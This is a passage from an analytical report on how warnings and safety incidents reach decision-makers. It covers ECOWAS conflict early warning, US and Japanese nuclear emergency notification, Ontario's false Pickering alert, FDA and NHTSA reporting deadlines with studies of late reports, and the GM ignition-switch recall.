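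But her interviewees also consistently named political will as a major obstacle. Heads of state invoke sovereignty, especially when a conflict exposes their own failures or weak legitimacy. Onwuka gives a similar explanation from inside ECOWAS, that governments hear a warning as criticism and their officials defend the government's record in regional meetings. The assessments that ECOWAS made of all 15 members between 2016 and 2019 may be an example. ECOWAS says some of the risks they identified later occurred but doesn't say how many did not, so we can't tell how accurate the warnings were.

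*Warning Without Response*, an article from New York University's Center on International Cooperation by Monnier, Benett and colleagues, attributes failures to act on warnings around the world to limited political will, institutional inertia and divided accountability. Decision-makers busy with existing crises ask for more data and certainty before they act on a risk, and no rule sets which warning should trigger which response. Sometimes nobody nearby has the means to respond. The article recommends clear thresholds for action, agreed procedures between agencies and flexible funding over several years.

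The Gambian case supports the argument for thresholds. ECOWAS had a rule for a president who overturns an election, and it acted on that rule within a day. It had no rule as definite for the arrests in April. But a government that knows the threshold can stay just below it, and a low threshold would produce more false alarms and more quarrels with member states.

Haken and colleagues focus more on the structure of the network. They argue that any single warning system will have gaps in its data and officials who block information, and that it will often alert the police or the army and then wait for a response that may never come. They recommend linking many systems so that a community leader or a civil-society group can respond when the government doesn't. Their best example is Partners for Peace, which has more than 10,000 members in Nigeria's oil-producing Niger Delta. Its field monitors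 report by text message, and local committees with contacts among security officers and traditional leaders handle urgent disputes.

They also note that decision-makers sometimes have too much information, while Monnier and colleagues describe leaders who ask for more. Both can be true of the same minister, who may receive dozens of reports and find no reason in them to act today. If so, ECOWARN would gain little from more event reports. It would gain more from the short statement that Haken and colleagues recommend, which describes what is likely to happen if the government does nothing.

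Linked networks work best for disputes that local people can settle, such as a quarrel over farmland that a town-hall meeting can calm. No committee in Banjul could have made Jammeh leave office. That took troops from several countries and the agreement of their presidents, so the slowest and most political tier was necessary in that case.

### A national tier under the government

The national centres carry a risk that the first design largely avoided, because they sit in the offices of people who may be causing the danger. Liberia's centre, for example, is attached to the vice-president's office, and Cabo Verde's to the prime minister's. Gnanguênon asks whether analysts recruited from the civil service can report a prolonged failure by their own government, and whether the reform has only moved the political obstacle from the regional to the national level. Some of the people she interviewed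 thought the safeguards sufficient, while others accepted the bias in order to involve the officials who have to respond.

Much depends on whether ECOWARN's monitors can keep filing their own reports to the regional system, as they still do. WANEP also has its own warning network, built to make up for late regional responses. A government that ignores its national centre therefore can't easily stop the same news from reaching Abuja. As with the Dutch laboratories that report to the national institute, the second route is valuable because it doesn't need approval through the first.

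ECOWAS lost three national centres, including the first it had opened, when Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left after a series of military coups and the sanctions that followed. Fifteen of the original 77 monitors were in these countries. The total has since recovered to 74 because most of the remaining members now have six monitors instead of five, but none are in the three countries that left. Haken and colleagues estimate that conflict killed about 15,900 people in West Africa in 2020, and that violent extremism in these three countries accounted for more than 8,500 of the deaths, over half the total.

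Onwuka says that ECOWAS is trying to fill the gap through civil-society groups, think tanks, local monitoring networks and the African Union. News software can still detect a large attack in Mali, but it will probably miss a threat in a remote village that no journalist has visited. The loss also matters to the remaining members, because violence has been spreading south from the Sahel into Benin, Togo and Côte d'Ivoire. Benin and Togo border Burkina Faso but do not yet have national centres. Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana do, and a 2026 workshop recommended that the two countries connect their situation rooms.

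## Nuclear power plants: telling local, state and federal bodies at once

In the United States, nuclear plants and their regulator decide most of what a warning requires in advance, whereas West African governments usually decide after the warning arrives. Plant operators compare their instrument readings with a list of triggers, and the result determines whom they call and how soon. The rules followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when the plant's first call to the federal regulator reached an answering service.

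### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

The accident began at about four on a Wednesday morning, when the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as designed, but then stuck open. Cooling water drained out for more than two hours. The operators thought the valve had closed, because a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. They also cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted.

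The main official account is the 1979 report of a commission that President Carter appointed and the mathematician John Kemeny chaired. It gives the following times, some of them approximate.

| Time | What happened | Time since the accident began |
|---|---|---|
| 4:00 a.m. | Pumps stop and the relief valve sticks open | 0 |
| 6:22 | Operators close a backup valve and stop the leak | 2 h 22 min |
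| Shortly before 7:00 | Plant declares a site emergency | Almost 3 h |
| Shortly after 7:00 | Plant calls the state emergency agency; nearby counties and the state's radiation experts hear soon afterwards | About 3 h |
| Shortly after 7:00 | Plant's call to the regional office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reaches an answering service | About 3 h |
| 7:24 | Plant declares a general emergency, its highest level | 3 h 24 min |
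| 7:45 | NRC's regional office opens and learns of the accident | 3 h 45 min |
| About 7:50 | Governor hears from the head of the state emergency agency | 3 h 50 min |
| 9:15 | Mayor of Harrisburg, about ten miles away, hears from a radio station in Boston | 5 h 15 min |

The answering service tried to reach the NRC's duty officer at home, but he had already left for work. This delayed the federal regulator by about 45 minutes, an example of the waiting time W from the first section. The state had almost no such delay because it heard within minutes of the declaration. For both, the largest delay was the three hours in which the operators did not understand what was happening to the reactor, which a better telephone line would not have shortened.

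Two days later, a mistaken warning reached the public before anyone at the plant had a chance to correct it. A helicopter measured a high radiation level directly above a vent at the plant. NRC staff at headquarters, a hundred miles away near Washington, had just calculated that a release could produce the same level on the ground, and they took the reading as confirmation. One of them telephoned the state emergency agency and recommended an evacuation. The agency told Dauphin County to expect an order within minutes, and the county's emergency director warned residents on the radio. The state's radiation experts, who had checked with the plant, thought an evacuation was unnecessary. The governor then called the NRC's chairman, who withdrew the recommendation.

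### Four classes with triggers

The NRC proposed changes in September and December 1979, and in January 1980 it held four regional workshops with state and local officials, power companies and the public. The final rule, published that August, made emergency plans a condition of running a reactor. Each plant now places an emergency in one of four classes. The triggers in the table are typical of the industry's common scheme. Several refer to the three barriers that hold radioactive material in: the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor's cooling system, and the containment building.

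| Class | Typical trigger | What the class sets in motion |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | The plant loses its outside power supply for more than 15 minutes | Officials know of a problem and can prepare |
| Alert | The plant loses, or may lose, the cladding or the cooling system | Emergency centres fill with staff |
| Site area emergency | The plant loses, or may lose, any two barriers | State and county prepare to protect the public |
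| General emergency | The plant has lost two barriers and has lost, or may lose, the third | Plant recommends shelter or evacuation; state or county decides |

The shift manager in the control room declares the emergency class, and the company's management, the county, the state and the NRC can't hold the declaration back. Engineers and regulators did most of the checking that each tier does in a sequential system years earlier, when they agreed which readings should count as which class. During an accident, the shift manager only has to determine whether the plant has crossed a threshold. The schemes also let the shift manager declare an emergency on judgement alone when something dangerous isn't on the list, which avoids the gap that China's network had for unlisted diseases.

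A nuclear plant must be able to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. It notifies them in parallel, often through a conference call that reaches the state and the counties together. nostem's *Q69 — Emergency Plan / Primary Communicator / Notification Timing* reproduces an exam question about this rule for operators at the Salem plant in New Jersey. In the correct answer, the 15 minutes start when the emergency is classified. In two of the wrong answers, they start when the communicator finishes filling in the contact form or acknowledges the shift manager's briefing.

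If the deadline for notifying a state runs from the declaration of an emergency, a plant could meet it by declaring late. The duty to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours has the same weakness. The rules adopted by NRC (2011) closed most of this gap. A plant must now be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of its operators having readings that show a trigger has been crossed. The 15 minutes start when the readings are available, even if nobody has looked at them. With another 15 minutes allowed for notification, a state should hear within 30 minutes of the first clear reading.

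The plant must then call the federal regulator, the NRC, immediately after telling the state or local agencies and no later than an hour after the declaration, according to eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The order makes sense because the state and the counties would carry out an evacuation. The call goes by a dedicated telephone system to the NRC's Headquarters Operations Center, where staff answer day and night. If that system fails, the plant must use any other method that gets the report through as soon as practical. For the three higher classes, it must also connect a data link within the hour so that NRC engineers can see readings from the reactor. Such a link would have helped on that Friday in 1979, when headquarters was working from a single number without its context. The NRC's separate rules for new reactor designs, also in eCFR, keep the one-hour limit.

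Much of the work is done before any accident. According to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, an applicant's first safety report must describe its arrangements with local, state and federal agencies and how it will notify them. The NRC also needs reasonable assurance that state and local authorities can carry out their own plans. For this it relies on the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), whose findings stand in a licensing case unless somebody rebuts them. FEMA bases its findings primarily on a review of the plans, according to the text in eCFR, and a plan that looks sound on paper may still fail in an accident.

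The system tolerates false alarms better than most because its lowest class, the unusual event, requires little action. One that turns out to be harmless leads only to a few telephone calls. The state or county decides whether to evacuate, so the most expensive step still depends on a second judgment from outside the plant.

### Whether plants meet the times

As a performance indicator, every plant reports to the NRC the percentage of classifications, notifications and recommendations to protect the public that its staff made correctly and on time over the previous two years. Nearly all of these come from drills and exercises, since real emergencies are rare. A plant that falls below 90% can expect extra inspection, and the NRC treats a result below 70% as more serious. Nearly all plants stay above 90%.

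That is good evidence that trained crews can classify an emergency and make the calls in the time allowed, but weaker evidence about a real accident. A drill crew knows that an emergency is coming, and the scenario's designers supply readings that point to one, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had a misleading light and more than a hundred alarms. The indicator also combines accuracy with speed and doesn't give times in minutes, so it can't show whether a late call was one minute late or forty.

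A score of 90% also leaves a large chance of at least one error or delay in a worsening accident. If the accident passes through three classes, the crew has to make three classifications and three notifications. If each has an independent 90% chance of being right and on time, all six succeed only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Still, one late call may do little harm if the state has already heard about the lower class.

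### Fukushima, March 2011

Japan also had triggers, set by a 1999 law that required a plant to report certain conditions to the government immediately. The tsunami reached the Fukushima Daiichi plant at about 3:35 p.m. on 11 March 2011 and cut most of its power. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), sent the first notice under the law at 3:42. At 4:45 it reported that it could no longer confirm that water was reaching two of the reactors, a condition that called for the prime minister to declare a nuclear emergency.

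The prime minister, Naoto Kan, made the declaration at 7:03 p.m., more than two hours later. The prefecture ordered people within 2 kilometres of the plant to leave at 8:50. At 9:23, Kan asked the governor and the mayors of Okuma and Futaba, the two towns that share the site, to evacuate everyone within 3 kilometres and keep people indoors out to 10. The national order came 4 hours and 38 minutes after the report that should have triggered it. The operator's part had taken minutes, about as fast as the American rules require. The rest of the time went to decisions in Tokyo, which would count as A in the first section's sum.

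The parliamentary inquiry surveyed 10,000 evacuees, and *80% of evacuees did not know about Fukushima crisis on 3/11* reports that only 15% of those from Okuma and Futaba knew of an accident by 10 p.m. That was 37 minutes after the national order, so some of the others probably learned soon afterwards, but it was more than six hours after TEPCO's first notice. In each of the 12 municipalities that later joined the evacuation zone, fewer than 20% of residents heard about the accident on 11 March. In some, the news took until 10 a.m. on 13 March to spread. The survey relied on people's memories of a chaotic night, but errors large enough to change the overall picture seem unlikely.

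At Fukushima, communication failed mostly before evacuation orders reached the municipalities. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima evacuees failed by information flow* reports that municipalities that received an order passed it to their residents within hours, but some that needed to evacuate never received one. Namie, a town just north of the plant, learned from television that it had to leave. Some orders came without explanation, so people left with only the barest necessities, and some did not realise they were leaving because of a nuclear accident. The earthquake had also knocked out telephone lines and crippled the emergency centre, about 5 kilometres from the reactors, where national, prefectural and local officials were supposed to meet. The plans relied on this one building for much of the coordination, and its staff eventually had to evacuate too.

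The radiation forecasts did not reach the towns in time to help. Japan had a computer system called SPEEDI to predict where a release would drift. The power failure had cut off the reactor data it needed, so its operators assumed a standard release and calculated the direction every hour. The results reached government offices in Tokyo, but the public first saw a SPEEDI map on 23 March. By then, many people from Namie had sheltered in a district to the north-west, the direction in which the heaviest contamination had fallen.

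The two official inquiries disagreed about how much the forecasts could have helped. The Investigation Committee's *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) records that the government's inquiry interviewed 772 people, including mayors and residents. That inquiry thought that even forecasts without release figures could have helped towns choose a safer direction. Its conclusions, in the Cabinet Secretariat's *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, list SPEEDI and the evacuation orders among the measures that took too little account of the victims' circumstances. The parliamentary inquiry doubted that the forecasts were accurate enough to guide the first evacuations. Both positions are reasonable, since a map of wind direction doesn't show when a reactor will leak but would still be useful to a mayor choosing between two roads.

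American practice would have avoided some of this delay, because county and state officials can order an evacuation without waiting for the federal government. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) adds that the president may support a precautionary evacuation even if the state has not asked for help. It is less clear that the American system would have coped with the earthquake, because notifying everyone at once requires working communication lines, and a disaster that wrecks a reactor may well cut them.

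### Pickering, 12 January 2020

Speed at the last step, from officials to the public, can also spread a false alarm. At 7:23 on a Sunday morning, an alert sent to phones, televisions and radios across Ontario falsely reported an incident at the Pickering nuclear station. The Government of Ontario published an inquiry into how the province's emergency operations centre sent the alert and why the correction took 108 minutes.

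At every change of shift, duty officers at the centre tested the alert system by logging in to the live version and out again, then sending a practice alert on a training version. The two versions looked alike, used the same password and could be open at the same time. That morning an officer who thought they had switched to the training version chose a ready-made message about Pickering and sent it to the whole province. The only ready-made messages were about nuclear accidents, and the practice copies were not marked as exercises. The officer had been in the job since November, was working a seventh day in a row, and had missed part of the training because of a flood.

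A single user could write and send an alert by re-entering a password. Staff understood that a manager was supposed to approve real alerts, but neither the software nor the written policy required it. The officer recognised the mistake at once and was on the phone to a supervisor by 7:25.

| Time | What happened | Minutes after the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 7:25 a.m. | Officer tells an off-duty supervisor that the alert was an error | 2 |
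| 7:41 | Deputy solicitor general, the ministry's senior official, learns of the error | 18 |
| 7:54 | The centre learns that The Weather Network, a television channel, has told viewers | 31 |
| 8:06 | The station's owner says on Twitter that the alert was an error | 43 |
| 8:10 | Ministry's communications staff send a draft of a second alert | 47 |
| 8:43 | Deputy solicitor general approves the wording | 80 |
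| 8:50 | Approved wording goes to the centre | 87 |
| 9:11 | Centre sends the second alert | 108 |

It took 18 minutes for the facts to reach the ministry's top officials and the other 90 to decide what to do about them. Supervisors were unsure whether a second alert should interrupt broadcasts and sound on phones as the first had. Pelmorex, the private company that runs the alert system, repeatedly advised against one, and later argued that it would undermine public trust. An unrelated power loss at Pickering during the night confused senior officials, some of whom thought for a while that it might explain the alert. At 8:15 the deputy solicitor general told the emergency managers that the deputy's office and the communications staff had to approve the wording. Five minutes after the approval, the solicitor general's office asked for another small edit.

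The centre's own policy required none of these approvals. Under its procedure for an alert "issued in error", the duty officer was to send an end message in the same format as the original. Nobody mentioned the procedure that morning, and the centre had no template for such a message. People spoke of retracting, cancelling, correcting or pulling down the alert, but they did not all mean the same thing by these words. The province had let one tired officer warn millions of people alone, but the correction involved six supervisors, a deputy minister, a communications office and a minister's staff.

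Pelmorex had a point about trust, because people who receive too many loud alerts may start to ignore them. But the people woken by the first message needed to receive the correction, and at 8:24 the Cabinet Office had raised the concern that a correction on television or Twitter would reach a different and smaller audience than a loud alert sent to every phone.

Requiring a second person to approve the alert would probably have stopped it and would have taken little time, since two duty officers were in the room. The requirement would have been harder to meet on other shifts, because new officers regularly worked alone and only one manager had a login. The province would have had to hire more staff or train the managers on call. Clear labels on the training version would have been cheaper and would not have slowed a real alert.

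A similar problem had occurred in Hawaii two years earlier, when a worker sent a false warning of a ballistic missile during a shift-change drill and the state took 38 minutes to correct it. FEMA then agreed to require that alert software let users preview and cancel a message. Trainees in Ontario raised the Hawaii case during their November 2019 course, but their instructors gave no specific guidance on preventing or responding to such an error.

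## Makers of medicines, devices and cars: reporting to the regulator

A company that sells medicines, medical devices or cars usually has to judge for itself whether a complaint points to a danger, whereas nuclear plants have agreed triggers for declaring an emergency. A report can lead to a warning label, a recall or a lawsuit, so the company has a reason to decide that the complaint isn't serious.

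This interest can affect a company's decisions even when its staff are honest. Suppose responding to a false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit and ignoring a real danger causes a loss of 9. Responding is then worthwhile overall if the danger is more than 10% likely to be real, since 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.1. Now suppose the company bears the whole loss from a false alarm but only a third of the loss from a real danger, and its customers bear the rest. For the company, responding is worthwhile only if the danger is more than 25% likely to be real, since 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.25. It will hold back signals it considers between 10% and 25% likely to be real. Fines and lawsuits lower the company's threshold by making it bear more of the loss. A reporting deadline instead forces the company to pass on the signal before it has finished judging it.

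### What starts the count

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines and medical devices, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates car safety.

| Product | What the company must report | Deadline | What starts the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | A reaction that is serious and not listed on the label | 15 calendar days | The company first receives the information |
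| Device | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would probably cause one if it happened again | 30 calendar days | Any employee becomes aware of it |
| Device, urgent | An event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public | 5 working days | A manager of technical, scientific or regulatory staff, or an employee who handles such reports, becomes aware that action is needed |
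| Vehicle | A safety defect | 5 working days | The company determines that the defect affects safety |

For medicines, eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* defines an adverse event as one that follows use of the drug "whether or not considered drug related", so a company that hears of a patient's liver failure can't wait to work out the cause before reporting it. But for events in the company's own studies of drugs already on sale, the 15-day reporting duty applies only if the company concludes that the drug may reasonably have caused the event.

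Reactions that are mild or already on the label go into periodic reports. These are due 30 days after the end of each quarter for the first three years after approval, and then 60 days after the end of each year. A reaction on the first day of a period can reach FDA about 4 months later for a new drug, and about 14 months later for an older one. Wrongly classing a serious reaction as mild can delay the report far longer than sending a 15-day report a week late.

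For devices, the reporting deadline runs from when any employee has information that reasonably suggests a reportable event, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021). A repair technician's knowledge is enough, even if the office that writes the reports has heard nothing. The same definition would matter at an AI developer, where an engineer may see an incident well before the staff who deal with regulators. Device companies must also report dangerous malfunctions that hurt nobody. Trend analysis can start the urgent deadline too, as eCFR's *In which circumstances must I submit a 5-day report?* lists it among the ways a company may learn that it has to act.

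A hospital has 10 working days to report a death or serious injury that a device may have caused. It reports a death to FDA and the maker in parallel, but a serious injury only to the maker, or to FDA if it doesn't know who the maker is. The maker then has 30 days to report the injury to FDA, so FDA may hear about it some 44 days after the hospital did, even if both meet their deadlines.

The deadline for vehicles is the shortest, but it appears the easiest to postpone because the five working days start only when the company decides that it has a safety defect. The duty to notify the World Health Organization has the same weakness. A federal court ruled in the 1980s that a car maker cannot escape the duty to report by declining to decide whether it has a defect. But the regulator can use that ruling only by proving what the company knew and when, usually years later.

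### Late reports about medicines

In *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (2015), Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic found that companies missed the 15-day deadline for 160,383 (9.94%) of the roughly 1.6 million reports that FDA received between January 2004 and June 2014.

Manufacturers' reports of deaths were late more often than their reports of other serious events. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events* puts the share that arrived on time at 88.3% for events in which the patient died and 90.7% for the others. According to Medical Xpress' *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA* (2015), 40,464 of the late reports concerned deaths. If death reports had been late only as often as the rest, about 8,000 fewer would have missed the deadline over ten and a half years. According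 to MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events*, death reports were still more likely to be late after the researchers adjusted for the patient's age, sex and weight, other prescriptions, who had reported the event to the company, and whether the report came on paper.

The delays were often long. Companies sent 6.4% of the death reports between 16 and 90 days after learning of the event, 2.5% between 91 and 180 days, and nearly 3% after more than 180 days. Checking a report could easily take an extra week, but it is unlikely to take six months.

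The gap between deaths and other events is too small to prove that companies were hiding deaths. Ma and colleagues suggest that companies instead spend more time verifying a death, but point out that the rule doesn't allow extra time for this. They also think their figures understate the problem, because FDA has sent warning letters to companies that allegedly classed serious events as less serious. Neither these events nor those that companies didn't report at all would appear in the study as late 15-day reports.

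Rita Redberg, the journal's editor, blamed late reports on the lack of consequences, noting that companies had faced no disciplinary action for them. FDA can withdraw its approval of a drug if the company fails to report as required. But that would also take the drug away from patients who need it, so such a drastic penalty is hard to use against a company that is three weeks late.

### Late reports about devices

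*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) is a similar study of devices. Redberg and one of the researchers from the drug study worked on it, so the two studies are not fully independent. It covers all 4,432,548 first reports that manufacturers sent to FDA's device database between September 2019 and December 2022, and compares the date when the company said it had learned of the event with the date when FDA received the report.

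| Time from the company's notice to FDA | Reports | Share of all reports | Share of reports with valid dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% | 84.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% | 5.3% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% | 10.8% |
| Missing or invalid dates | 685,094 | 15.5% | – |

BMJ Group's press release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* opens with a figure of more than 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline. That figure includes all the reports with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time. The share of late reports was therefore between 13.5% and 29%, and it was 16% among the reports with usable dates. Two thirds of the late reports took more than six months.

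Reports of deaths were late less often than other device reports, unlike in the drug study. Based on the counts in the press release, 7.4% of death reports were late, compared with 12.8% of injury reports and 14.0% of malfunction reports. Companies may give priority to deaths, but the categories are also unreliable. MedTech Dive notes that reports often list a patient's death as an injury or a malfunction. It is more worrying that 22.4% of dated reports about the highest-risk class of device were late, compared with only 6.9% for the lowest.

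Three of the 3,028 manufacturers studied in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025) sent 54.8% of the late reports: Becton Dickinson (25.2%), Medtronic (19.5%) and Dentsply (10.1%). If they had sent all their reports on time, the share of dated reports that were late would have fallen from 16% to about 7%. Most companies seem able to meet a 30-day deadline, so the FDA could probably remove much of the delay by dealing with a handful of firms.

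The late reports also tended to arrive in batches. One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of all late reports, or roughly 42,000. Its maker sent on-time reports steadily throughout the period but sent all the late ones in the month it recalled the device. Everhart told AHCJ (*Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says*, 2025) that the bunching suggests companies were holding information, "maybe not in a nefarious way". Batches are particularly harmful because FDA cannot see a trend build over a year if all the reports arrive at the end.

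A Becton Dickinson spokesperson said that the reports came from a review of 2 million service records going back to 2018, which followed an inspection in March 2020, and not from customer complaints the company had been slow to report. If so, the company's service staff had the information, but the people who wrote reports to FDA had not looked for it. That would not be concealment, but it left FDA just as uninformed. Under the "any employee" definition, the reporting period may well have started when a technician wrote the record.

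The study relies on dates that the companies supplied, so a company that entered a date of awareness later than the true one would appear to have reported on time. The study also couldn't measure whether late reports harmed any patients. Everhart and his colleagues want the FDA to make the date field compulsory, send warning letters and publish the names of companies with many late reports.

### Why companies check first

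Companies have some good reasons to check a complaint before they forward it. Many first reports are poor. A relative may call to say that a patient died after taking a tablet, without knowing the dose, the dates or what else the patient was taking. Brajdih Čendak (2025), in *Quality of Reports on Drug Toxicity in Eudravigilance*, explains that a medical reviewer needs enough good information about the drug, the patient and the event to judge with some confidence whether the drug caused the event.

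The rules address this with staged reports. A drug company must send what it has within 15 days, investigate promptly, and send any new information within 15 days of receiving it. If it can't find the facts, it keeps a record of its attempts. A device maker that lacks some details must explain why and supply them later, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*. The maker still has to contact the hospital, test the device and look for the cause, but the regulator doesn't have to wait for the results.

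A doctor, a hospital and the patient's family may all report the same event, which creates duplicates. The device rule lets a company file one report when several sources describe the same event in the same patient. For medicines, the first report and every follow-up carry the same identification number, so FDA can match them. A distributor named on a drug's label may send its reports to the company that holds the approval instead of to FDA, which avoids double filing. The distributor has 5 days to do this and the company then has 15 days to report to FDA, so the extra tier can add 5 days.

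Companies also worry about liability. Under both the drug rule and the device rule, a report is not necessarily an admission that the product caused the harm, and the company may deny that it did. This protection is probably weaker than it looks, because FDA may publish device reports after removing trade secrets and personal details, and lawyers and journalists can then search them. But late reporting is also a legal risk, since a jury may punish a company more severely for having known and kept quiet.

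The device rule allows some checking before the first report. A company need not report if it has information that would lead a doctor, nurse or other qualified person to reasonably conclude that the device wasn't the cause. This lets the company filter out obvious false alarms. It has to keep the information on file, so FDA inspectors can later check whether it filtered out too much.

### Reports that bypass the company or the national office

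Ma and colleagues suggested that FDA could recommend that doctors and patients, who can report to either FDA or the manufacturer, report directly to FDA. *Study calls for proactive surveillance of device AEs* (Schneider, 2020) describes a commentary in which Madris Tomes, a former FDA analyst, made a similar proposal for devices. She wants doctors to report faulty devices to FDA and send the maker a copy at the same time. This parallel notification would still let the maker investigate. Tomes sells software that finds patterns in such reports, so she has a commercial interest in better data, but her argument does not depend on that interest.

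FDA would have to handle many more unfiltered reports, though. It already received an average of about 3,600 first reports a day from device makers during the BMJ study, and more than 95% of reports in its device database come from manufacturers. If doctors sent their reports to FDA first, it would have to make the phone calls that the rules now require of companies. The existing system still relies heavily on direct reports. In a study of 93 FDA safety warnings about devices from 2011 to 2019, 44 began with a report from a patient, a health worker or a manufacturer, and 32 began with FDA's own inspections or other inquiries.

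The European Union kept companies as the first tier but removed national authorities from the route to the central database. Until November 2017, a company generally reported a suspected reaction to the authority of the country where it happened, and that authority passed the report to EudraVigilance, the database of the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Companies now report directly to EudraVigilance, which forwards each case to the country concerned, as The Pharmaceutical Journal's *European Medicines Agency new adverse drug reactions system to go live* explains. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* calls this the "single submission" model. As in the Chinese disease network, several tiers can read the same entry.

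For a serious reaction, a company had 15 days to tell the national authority, which then had up to 15 days to forward the case. The longest lawful delay before a report reached the database has therefore fallen from about 30 days to 15. The typical delay presumably fell by less, since many authorities would have forwarded reports well before their deadline. There seems to be no published comparison of actual delays before and after the change, so the claim that it speeds up detection of safety problems is plausible but unmeasured. National authorities still forward the reports they receive from patients and doctors.

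The change also let more people look for patterns. EMA began registering companies for its data analysis system in June 2017, and *QPPV Update* (2017) reports that 6,266 users had access by 6 December. European law requires companies to monitor the database and tell the regulators about any validated safety signal. A company can therefore find a case there that a doctor never reported to it. Its competitors and the regulators can see the same case, which makes it harder to ignore.

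The EU's reporting deadlines for device makers depend on how serious the event is. A maker has 2 calendar days to report a serious threat to public health, 10 to report a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and 15 to report other serious incidents. All three are shorter than the standard American limit of 30 days.

### General Motors, 2002 to 2014

Reporting deadlines don't govern what happens to a complaint inside a company before anyone calls it a safety defect. In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small General Motors (GM) cars, the ignition switch turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move the key out of the "run" position, which cut the engine, made the car harder to steer and brake, and disabled the airbags. GM recalled 2.6 million cars in 2014, when it linked the switch to at least 13 deaths. Its compensation fund later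 accepted claims for 124 deaths.

GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) is the main account of the case. His law firm was already GM's outside counsel, according to Insurance Journal (2014), so the inquiry was not independent. But it severely criticized GM's staff, and the main dates are not in dispute.

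| Date | What happened | Time since the first internal file |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | A GM engineer approves the switch although it is weaker than GM's specification | – |
| November 2004 | Engineers open a file on Cobalts that stall when the driver knocks the key | 0 |
| March 2005 | GM closes the file without a repair, partly because of cost | 4 months |
| December 2005 | A bulletin tells dealers to advise customers to take heavy items off their key rings | 1 year |
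| April 2006 | The engineer approves a stronger switch but keeps the old part number | 1 year 5 months |
| February 2007 | A Wisconsin state trooper's crash report links the switch to airbags that didn't open | 2 years 3 months |
| Mid-2011 | GM opens a formal investigation into the airbag failures | More than 6½ years |
| April 2013 | An expert for a family suing GM shows that the switch had changed | 8 years 5 months |
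| December 2013 | GM's recall committee postpones its decision | 9 years 1 month |
| 31 January 2014 | The committee orders a recall | 9 years 2 months |
| 7 February 2014 | GM notifies NHTSA | 9 years 2 months |

GM sent its notice on the last of the five working days allowed after the committee's decision on Friday 31 January, but long after its staff had understood the danger. In May 2014 GM admitted to NHTSA that it had missed the deadline and paid $35 million, the maximum penalty then available. In a 2015 settlement with federal prosecutors, it admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect from about the spring of 2012, which would make the notice well over a year and a half late. The complaints had begun more than seven years before that spring, and for most of those years GM had not determined that it had a safety defect.

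### An "astonishing number of committees"

In the early years, the problem went to two committees that considered changes to cars already in production, the Current Production Improvement Team and the Vehicle and Process Integration Review. According to Valukas, the second included engineers from across the vehicle so that they would recognise when a fault in one part affected another. They should have asked whether the airbags could still deploy with the key in the wrong position.

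Nobody made that connection, because the engineers had classed the stalling as an inconvenience to customers and not as a safety problem. Drivers could still steer and brake with more effort, and the engineers didn't realise that turning off the key also turned off the airbags. The committees therefore weighed the cost of a new switch against the benefit, as was normal for a matter of convenience, and found no solution worth the money. Each later group started from the same classification, so the extra committees delayed the response without making the assessment more accurate.

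Different groups at GM also held separate pieces of the evidence that would have exposed the error. GM's lawyers were settling claims from crashes, and outside counsel warned them that a jury might award punitive damages. The engineer who approved the stronger switch kept the old part number, so investigators who later wondered why only older Cobalts had the airbag problem had no reason to suspect the switch. The trooper's report had been in GM's files since 2007. GM's product safety team had tried to reproduce the drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot.

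NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) reproduces a passage in which Valukas wrote that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees" and that he could not establish who the decision-maker was. Employees described the "GM nod", when everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan that nobody intends to carry out, and the "GM salute", crossed arms with fingers pointing at others to show that responsibility lies elsewhere. Some took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the lawyers didn't want any. A nuclear plant avoids unclear responsibility by leaving the decision to one shift manager.

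Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* disputes that engineers innocently misunderstood stalling. The Center, a consumer campaign group, points out that GM had already fought and lost a court case over whether loss of power on the road is a safety defect, and that stalling had been the subject of more than 300 recalls. It also complains that Valukas interviewed more than 230 people but asked nobody about the original choice of the weaker design in 2001. These are good reasons to doubt that ignorance explains everything. According to DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said the report had found no conspiracy to conceal the facts and no evidence that any employee traded safety against cost. But GM closed a file partly because of cost, which is hard to reconcile with the second finding unless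 the engineers sincerely thought safety wasn't involved.

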